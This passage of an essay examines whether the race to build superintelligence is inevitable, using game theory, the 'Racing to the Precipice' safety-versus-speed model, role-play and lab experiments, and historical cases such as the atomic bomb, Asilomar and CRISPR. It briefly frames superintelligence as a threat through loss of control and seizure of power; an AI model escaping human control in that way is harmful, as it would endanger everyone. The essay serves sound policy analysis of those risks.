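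The competitive-choice view is strongest if the real situation is a stag hunt. The same people, with the same technology and interests, could then either race or all hold back, and holding back would not require anyone to give up an outcome they preferred. In a prisoner's dilemma, the race still consists of human choices, but no developer acting alone has a good reason to choose differently. Somebody has to change the payoffs first, for example with a law or treaty that punishes racing. That is also a human choice, but people outside the race usually make it.

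Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma becomes easier if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each developer waits until the other races, then races forever. Waiting earns 3 in every round, while racing first earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, waiting is at least as good when 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. Jervis observes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely can be analysed much like a stag hunt.

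The AI race may not last that many rounds. A developer who thinks the first superintelligence will settle the contest has no later rounds to worry about. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, acknowledge that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. They also point out that the race might never end, with companies competing to stay ahead year after year, as they do in other industries. In that case, threats and promises would still work.

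### Which game are AI developers playing?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that once students fully understand the argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic, many ask, "Why are we still building this?" The usual answer is that if we don't, a rival will. That answer is equally good in both games, because racing is the right response to a rival who races. It doesn't show that anybody would race against a rival who had stopped.

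In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of Americans who want to race, chiefly that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow. A rival government that believed this would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by sabotaging or bombing data centres. A machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Even if the machine stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have more power than a democracy could easily check. A government that took these risks seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

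*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The argument works only for a government that thinks winning is dangerous enough. Suppose a government values a win under its own control at 10, waiting together at 6 and a loss of control at 0. If it estimates its chance of keeping control at *q*, racing alone is worth 10*q*, which is better than waiting together when *q* is above 60%. A government this confident is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried one is in a stag hunt, even if their machines are identical. Worse, the two may face each other without knowing it. The worried government would gladly wait, but not if it suspects that its rival is confident.

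Neither game covers the case in which developers would rather have both sides race than both wait. Some people, apparently including those at the automation start-up Mechanize, have this preference. If the developers on both sides share it, the race poses no dilemma for them, though it may for everyone else.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that AI could fail catastrophically. The standard theory of investment predicts that people will delay a large, irreversible step when its results are very uncertain. Tan explains the rush with a preemption game, in which each side moves early because the other might move first. In this model, even a smaller disaster would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything.

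*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The criticism is reasonable because governments can bargain, threaten, inspect and cooperate partially, and a table with four boxes leaves out all of these options. Such tables are better for exposing bad arguments than for predicting what a government will do. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a series of games between the United States and China instead of a single one, which is at least closer to how the two countries interact.

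### The fear of being left behind

Jervis added the security dilemma, which Rousseau's hunters didn't face. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the navy Britain once needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. Some AI developers describe their own position in similar terms. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in its owner's software, for example, is also good at finding them in other people's.

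Jervis gives an example of how this fear can narrow people's thinking. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favored building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build a railway. Arguments for an AI race often leave out the same possibility, that neither side builds.

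According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the loss a state would suffer if it were exploited, which is *b* in the formula above. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. He quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." Whether the United States could survive falling behind was also the central question in the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union temporarily got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain.

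The claim that the first superintelligence will win everything therefore does a lot of damage if people believe it, even if it is false. It makes being left behind look unbearable, so each side needs to trust the other more before it will wait. Jervis thinks the best situation is one in which a state would lose little if the other side cheated but a lot if cooperation broke down altogether. He also expects the dilemma to be milder when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful on the last point, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems doubtful now that private companies are trying to build superintelligence with the same chips and data centres that serve their customers.

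Askell and colleagues list five things that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: more trust, more to gain if everyone cooperates, less to lose from being cheated, less to gain from cheating, and more to lose if everybody cheats. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is not enough, because a developer does better by racing alone than by waiting together with its rival. If a promise to share the benefits raised the score for waiting together from 3 to 5, the game would become a stag hunt, in which trust matters. If a law took 2 points from every racer, waiting would be best whatever the rival did, so trust would no longer be needed.

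Drug companies also gain by getting to market first, yet they don't compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make selling unsafe products expensive. They are less sure that companies can regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body with real penalties.

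They also admit that being first may matter less than developers suppose. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and some economists think latecomers often do better. If that is true of AI, the incentive to race is weaker than either table suggests.

### Racing to the Precipice

A real developer can give up a little safety for a little speed, rather than choosing between only two options as in the tables. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

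A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case to work through has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ.

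1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does so, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the payoff to the team behind is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. It therefore has no reason to overtake when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
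5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to the team behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | None | 0.8 |

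The rows differ only in how much the teams dislike each other. Neither team becomes more capable, nobody signs a treaty, and the technology is just as dangerous, but both teams are much better off when they dislike each other less.

The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the trailing team's. The leader cuts corners because its rival would rather gamble than lose. A leader who wants to be careful therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory tolerable to the loser, for example by promising to share the benefits. But the loser would have to believe the promise, and might have no way to enforce it once a superintelligence exists.

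Capability gaps are rarely known in advance, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum, *µ*. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

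| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

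In the model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader who doesn't know that a rival is close behind has less reason to take risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the parameters. When enmity is low and taking risks gives a large advantage, making everyone's capability public can be safer.

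This is in tension with the advice of Askell and colleagues and of Katzke and Futerman, who want developers to see more of each other's work. Trust requires knowing whether a rival is keeping its word, while the danger in the model comes from knowing how close a rival is. Inspectors could in theory report only whether a rival is keeping its word, but a team that visits a data centre to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model will probably learn a good deal about what the owner can do.

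More recently, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They too found that competition among more companies raises the risk, because when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a company that stays out may suffer the same disaster if someone else causes it. Mergers can help in both models, and limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can also help in the newer one. But mergers also concentrate power, which is one of the dangers that worry Katzke and Futerman.

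*Racing to the Precipice* shows how rivalry could affect the form advanced AI takes, and in particular how safe it is. It doesn't address whether people could refrain from building AI, because every team in its model competes and one always wins. It neither supports nor undermines the claim that AI arrives only because of rivalry.

### Races in role-play

The players in mathematical race models are assumed to calculate, so researchers have also asked volunteers to play games to see what people do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced a game in which people take the parts of governments and AI companies. It was meant to reveal plausible futures and critical decisions, and to teach the players something. The game became Intelligence Rising, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions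 held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had as many as 60. The players formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies, usually American and Chinese. In each turn, which stood for two years, a team chose up to two policies and decided how to spend its research effort. It could keep either secret. A facilitator worked out the results, partly with dice, and a team that deployed transformative AI had to roll to find out whether the AI was safe.

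When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until near the end. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually broke the agreement in secret.

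No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and the conference sessions all took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Stopping seems to be easier when nobody is about to win. Some players did pause before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better.

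The facilitators also came to think that a good ending usually required an agreement that the winner would leave other states their independence and values. In terms of Armstrong's model, such an agreement lowers the enmity of the team that is behind. But the facilitators could not say what would stop a winner from breaking it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has weaknesses. Three of the four designed the game, ran it and interpreted it, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules also encouraged a race. Teams had victory conditions, companies pulled ahead unless governments acted early, and the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. The setting alone might explain why nobody waited, since players who delayed at the end of an afternoon's game would not find out what happened, and those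 who went ahead risked nothing.

### A laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points. If the players tied, each won 50.

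A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, the average length the rules implied, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each have 68 points before any setback. Allowing for the risk of a setback, they would average about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. In the 10% group, racing together was slightly better than being careful together, so there was no real dilemma. In the other two groups, a pair that always chose Unsafe would average far less than a pair that always chose Safe. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, with a setback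 risk of at most 10% even in the 90% group.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of how much each person liked risk did not predict their choices. People chose Unsafe more often in a group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later. Those with a high maximum still chose it often, perhaps because a single Unsafe move offered a large benefit relative to its risk.

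The researchers then looked for other patterns. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the stag hunt, in which people race when they expect others to. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the estimate was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

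The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead went with fewer Unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so (*p* = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Players also get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the effect of their position is hard to separate from the habits that produced it.

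Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. That comparison would be the most useful for understanding what causes a race. A setback also harmed only the reckless player, who lost some points. An AI disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, and volunteers might behave quite differently if they could hurt strangers.

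Companies and governments also differ from volunteers in other ways. A chief executive answers to investors and regulators, may go to prison for breaking the law, and has years to build or lose a reputation. A government has advisers, spies, elections and an army, and can change the rules during the game. Some of these differences would make restraint easier, while others, such as investors who want a return, would make it harder. The role-plays and the experiment suggest that ordinary people, even those who worry about AI, will race when the rules reward it. They don't show what the rules are for OpenAI or the Chinese government, or how either would act with real lives and money at stake.

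## The historical record: inventions made twice and technologies held back

Players in a game risk very little when they race, whereas the people in historical cases had real money, weapons and lives at stake. Both sides of the argument about inevitability can find support in these cases. Inventors have often reached the same result independently, which suggests that no particular person's choice mattered much. But scientists and governments have also held back technologies they could have developed, and some very expensive races were against rivals who were not racing.

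### The same invention, more than once

In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of a telephone with the US patent office within hours of each other. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber collected cases like this in 1917 as evidence of an "inexorable order" in the advance of civilisation. Five years later the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Sociologists call these multiple discoveries, or multiples. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four people discovered sunspots in 1611.

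Ogburn thought that the stock of existing inventions explained this better than need did. People had always wanted to travel faster and to keep babies alive, but had lacked the means. Once they had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them. As the stock of inventions grew, people would invent more. This is an early account of technical momentum, but a cautious one, because Ogburn compared the process to compound interest and then noted that the number of patents granted in the United States between 1840 and 1920 had risen more like a straight line.

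The list is rougher than its length suggests. Ogburn and Thomas put question marks beside many of the dates and admitted that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. The dates for some discoveries are also far apart. Mendel presented his laws of heredity to a scientific society in 1865, hardly anyone took notice, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Sociologists can count this as a multiple discovery, but it can also serve as an example of a science arriving 35 years late.

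The sociologist Robert Merton did the most to turn the list into a theory. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. In an earlier paper, quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. Some discoveries have a single discoverer because nobody else has any occasion to make them once the news spreads. But this explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, because a discovery with one discoverer no longer counts against it.

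*Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of the electric light that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again. The closest substitute is to look at discoveries that the first discoverer kept quiet about. Many of the results of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, were still unknown after his death, and other people made the same discoveries independently. This is good evidence that science could do without any particular scientist. Merton still thought that geniuses made a difference, because one genius did the work of a considerable number of less gifted people, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

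### The inventions that nobody made

Merton also warned against reading too much into multiples. He observed that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. If a funding agency cut the number of researchers to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

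The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if one treats discovery as a matter of luck. Suppose that an average of *μ* people would make each possible discovery in a given decade if none of them heard about the others. If their successes are independent and individually unlikely, the chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is e^(−*μ*), and the chance that exactly one person does is *μ*e^(−*μ*). This gives:

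| Average number of discoverers (*μ*) | Nobody | One person | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

When *μ* is 1, about 42% of the discoveries people make are multiples, yet people miss more than a third of the discoveries they could have made that decade. Ogburn and Thomas could not have compiled a list of things that nobody invented. A historian with only the record of successes would see many multiples and might conclude that everything gets invented as soon as it can be.

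Penicillin was developed late despite existing knowledge and a clear need. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people had noticed for thousands of years that moulds and other fungi stopped infections from growing. Alexander Fleming noticed it again in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

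Multiples also don't show why people were working on the same problem. Merton cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent spur to their work after curiosity. Competition between people may therefore explain some of what looks like the momentum of technology. It may also explain near-simultaneous results from AI companies. These companies hire one another's staff, so they are less independent than Newton and Leibniz were.

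### Opening the door and walking through it

Inventing something does not commit anyone to using it. The historian Alex Roland makes this argument about weapons in *War and Technology* (2016), where he compares technology to an open door. Dafoe thought competition would force people through that door. According to Jedlička's summary of the book in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), people choose whether to open the door by inventing something, and then choose whether to walk through it by adopting the invention. In modern times, those who want to go through may hire others to open it.

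Ogburn and Thomas's list mostly shows which inventions became possible. It includes the balloon and the flying machine, but doesn't show how many of either an air force will buy. The people who adopt an invention also choose among versions of it, and demand for the invention doesn't by itself make any one version inevitable. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because of the influence the electric power industry had over consumers decades ago.

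Roland's distinction may matter less for superintelligence than for guns. A government can keep a new missile in a warehouse, but an AI system that its developers could not control might become dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone had decided to adopt it.

### Technologies people held back

Nuclear weapons have spread less widely than people once feared. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted nine at the start of 2026, as reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

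Kennedy meant his numbers as a warning more than a forecast. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said this was what might happen "unless we are successful". Governments agreed to a partial ban later that year and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Countries that could have built bombs had other reasons to hold back, including the expense, pressure from the superpowers, and protection by an ally that already had them. Their restraint has lasted for decades but has not been complete. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. All four had enemies they feared, much as Dafoe's theory of selection would predict.

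Non-proliferation limited which countries had nuclear weapons but did not prevent their development. The superpowers that urged restraint on others went on building thousands.

Biologists tried something more modest in the 1970s. They had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for resuming. They matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment and ruled out the most dangerous work for the time being. The moratorium held until the people who had called it ended it after a few months. Authorities relaxed many of the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar delayed research only a little, but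 it changed how people did the work. The researchers were few, knew one another, and mostly depended on public money, so rules attached to grants could cover most of them.

Biological weapons are the most discouraging case. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give them up, and it destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted to only in 1992. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, attributes this at least partly to Soviet leaders' mistaken belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat.

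If that is right, the Americans waited and the Soviets raced anyway, because they did not believe the Americans were waiting. The convention had no inspections that might have persuaded them. But inspections would have helped only if the Soviet leaders preferred that neither side have the weapons, and they may have wanted an advantage instead.

By the mid-2010s, laboratories in many countries had CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of changing genes. Researchers who could have used it to make heritable changes in children mostly refrained, because mistakes would pass to later generations and because many people thought it wrong to design a child. That restraint lasted until November 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him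 to prison.

Other governments did not treat the twins as a Chinese lead they had to close. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, even though such changes might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement holds them back. As with cloning, however, any national advantage would take decades to appear, so the case doesn't show how governments behave when a rival could gain an advantage within a year.

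### When the restrained technology is worth a fortune

Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, from genetically modified food to vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces that are "feebler than commonly thought". Some examples are weaker than others. Grace wonders whether some of the weapons on the list were ever much use, and several other technologies, such as fracking, met resistance in some countries but flourished elsewhere.

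AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three that the researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. One of their reasons is that nobody has shown it to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments.
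- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran no such trial for covid until regulators had already approved several vaccines.

In medicine and nuclear power, the regulators who decide what is safe do not share in the profits. The public will blame them for approving something harmful, but hardly anyone thanks them for approving something good or notices when they block it.

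Nuclear power also shows that people can interrupt a technology's progress. The cost of a new technology often falls as people keep buying it and builders gain experience, roughly as *C* = *C*₁*x*^(−*b*), where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number built so far and *b* measures how fast builders learn. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by about 20%. Nuclear plants seem to have followed such a curve until around 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost discouraged new orders.

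Society lost a great deal in all three cases, but it is much less clear that anyone in a position to act gave up a large profit. AI Impacts itself regards this as the biggest weakness of its evidence. A drug company that had finished its covid vaccine two months sooner would not necessarily have sold many more doses. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for.

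### Races against rivals who were not racing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would have a bomb before anyone else.

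In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Its experts thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Meanwhile, the American effort, the Manhattan Project, grew to 0.4% of the country's economic output in its peak year.

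Near the end of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned that the Germans had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. He had joined the project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, so he left. Officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from telling his colleagues why. According to Daniel Ellsberg, one of Belfield's main sources, no other scientist resigned. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

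This is about as close as history comes to a test of what happens when a rival is removed. Fear of Germany explains why scientists started the work, but not why nearly all of them finished it. The test is imperfect because the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But the project had also acquired factories, a large staff and many people who had spent years on it, so a race can apparently create its own reasons to continue.

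Belfield thinks the scientists' campaign may have brought the bomb forward by as much as a decade, because a government at peace would have struggled to justify the expense. A bomb in the mid-1950s would have arrived after Stalin's death, when Belfield thinks the prospects for international control might have been much better. Belfield acknowledges that this is speculation. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it relied heavily on secrets its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, so we can't tell from that date how soon another country would have built one on its own.

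Ellsberg had a similar experience at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

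In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages", and the Americans had believed him. They had made a similar mistake with bombers a few years earlier, building more than 2,500 of their own while the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the model they feared.

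In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far ahead has room to be careful. The Americans had ten times as many missiles as the Soviets but thought they were behind. Better information could have spared them much fear, but Belfield says it did not slow the build-up once they had it.

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had chosen cases that suited his warning, and he agreed that the cases don't establish a general pattern. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Another reader argued that the Manhattan Project was the right decision given what people knew in 1939, because even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly was intolerable. Belfield accepts that the early decision was defensible. The same reasoning could justify an AI race against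 a rival who might not be racing, unless the people who feared that rival could check whether it was.

### Whether, when and in what form

Sorting the cases by what people's decisions changed gives this picture:

| Case | Did the technology still arrive? | Effect on timing | Effect on form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Perhaps a decade earlier | Made in secret and first used in war |
| Intercontinental missiles | Yes | Perhaps five years earlier | A hurried build-up during a tense period |
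| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, in nine countries | Decades of delay elsewhere | Few owners, some with huge arsenals |
| Gene splicing | Yes | A few months later | Stricter laboratory precautions |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Unclear | Banned, then developed in secret |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes, in 2018 | Some years later | Isolated and illegal |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Slower in many countries | Banned in Italy, common in France |

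No case in the table shows a technology being prevented permanently. The better candidates, such as human cloning, are too recent to prove that restraint can last. This fits Bostrom's conjecture that people eventually obtain the important capabilities, and it weakens the case that a ban could last forever. The evidence that timing and form are inevitable is much weaker. Technologies could have arrived ten or twenty years earlier or later, and the number of owners could have been very different.

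The table is biased, though, because a technology that people abandoned early leaves little for historians to study. People may have dropped some ideas in meetings that nobody recorded. The record therefore probably understates how often restraint succeeds. A list of multiples has a similar bias, because it leaves out failed attempts at invention.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

The commercial value of AI makes restraint harder, because a company that gives up on better AI may lose its customers to a competitor, whereas a country that gives up the bomb saves money. AI Impacts expects AI developers to be able to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could. But companies that sell openly need courts, banks and customers, so they are easier to regulate than a Soviet weapons laboratory was. They could also go on selling ordinary AI under a ban on superintelligence,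 much as countries without nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, though the line between ordinary AI and superintelligence would be harder to draw than the line between a reactor and a bomb.

Grace questions whether superintelligence has any commercial value. If it would probably destroy its makers, Grace argues, building it is as pointless as eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty. But while everyone knows that eating sand is harmful, some developers expect to stay in control of a superintelligence.

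Few developers can build frontier AI, which makes restraint easier, at least for now. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues that AI is too centralized to be inevitable. It counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and two countries in the race. By contrast, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea managed to build them. The essay undercounts the companies, since Google is also at the frontier, but its argument still holds. When only a handful of teams can make a discovery, one or two of them stopping may have a large effect on when it happens. That would change if training a powerful system became cheap enough for dozens of teams.

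The same concentration comes from a physical bottleneck. Frontier developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it on chips and data centres that are hard to hide, whereas He Jiankui needed only a laboratory. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium, than to gene editing or germ warfare. But each new bomb requires more of that material, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it and run it with much less computing power than it took to train.

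Inspectors who find a data centre may also be unable to tell what it is used for. AI Impacts observes that a half-built nuclear power plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the machines or to records of their use. Without such access, an AI treaty could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did, when one side refused to believe that the other was keeping its promise.

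The precedents may also set too low a standard. The danger from nuclear power plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. Non-proliferation can count as a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everyone, a ban would fail the first time a developer broke it, and its only benefit would be whatever people had done with the extra time.

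## What AI companies and governments have done since 2015

OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, began with the claim that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public after Musk sued OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

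Altman suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" and thought many of the fifty or so best researchers would join. In the longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he also proposed that some sort of nonprofit hold the technology for the world, while the staff earned about what a startup pays. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation", Tom's Hardware reports.

The part of the email that mentions Google is about who builds AI first, which affects the form AI takes. On whether AI will arrive at all, Altman offered only his opinion that it almost certainly would, which he used as a reason to join the race. Private emails are usually better evidence of motives than public essays, but Altman was trying to win Musk over. In a 2016 email also quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won. If Musk already thought so in 2015, Altman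 had chosen the argument most likely to appeal to him.

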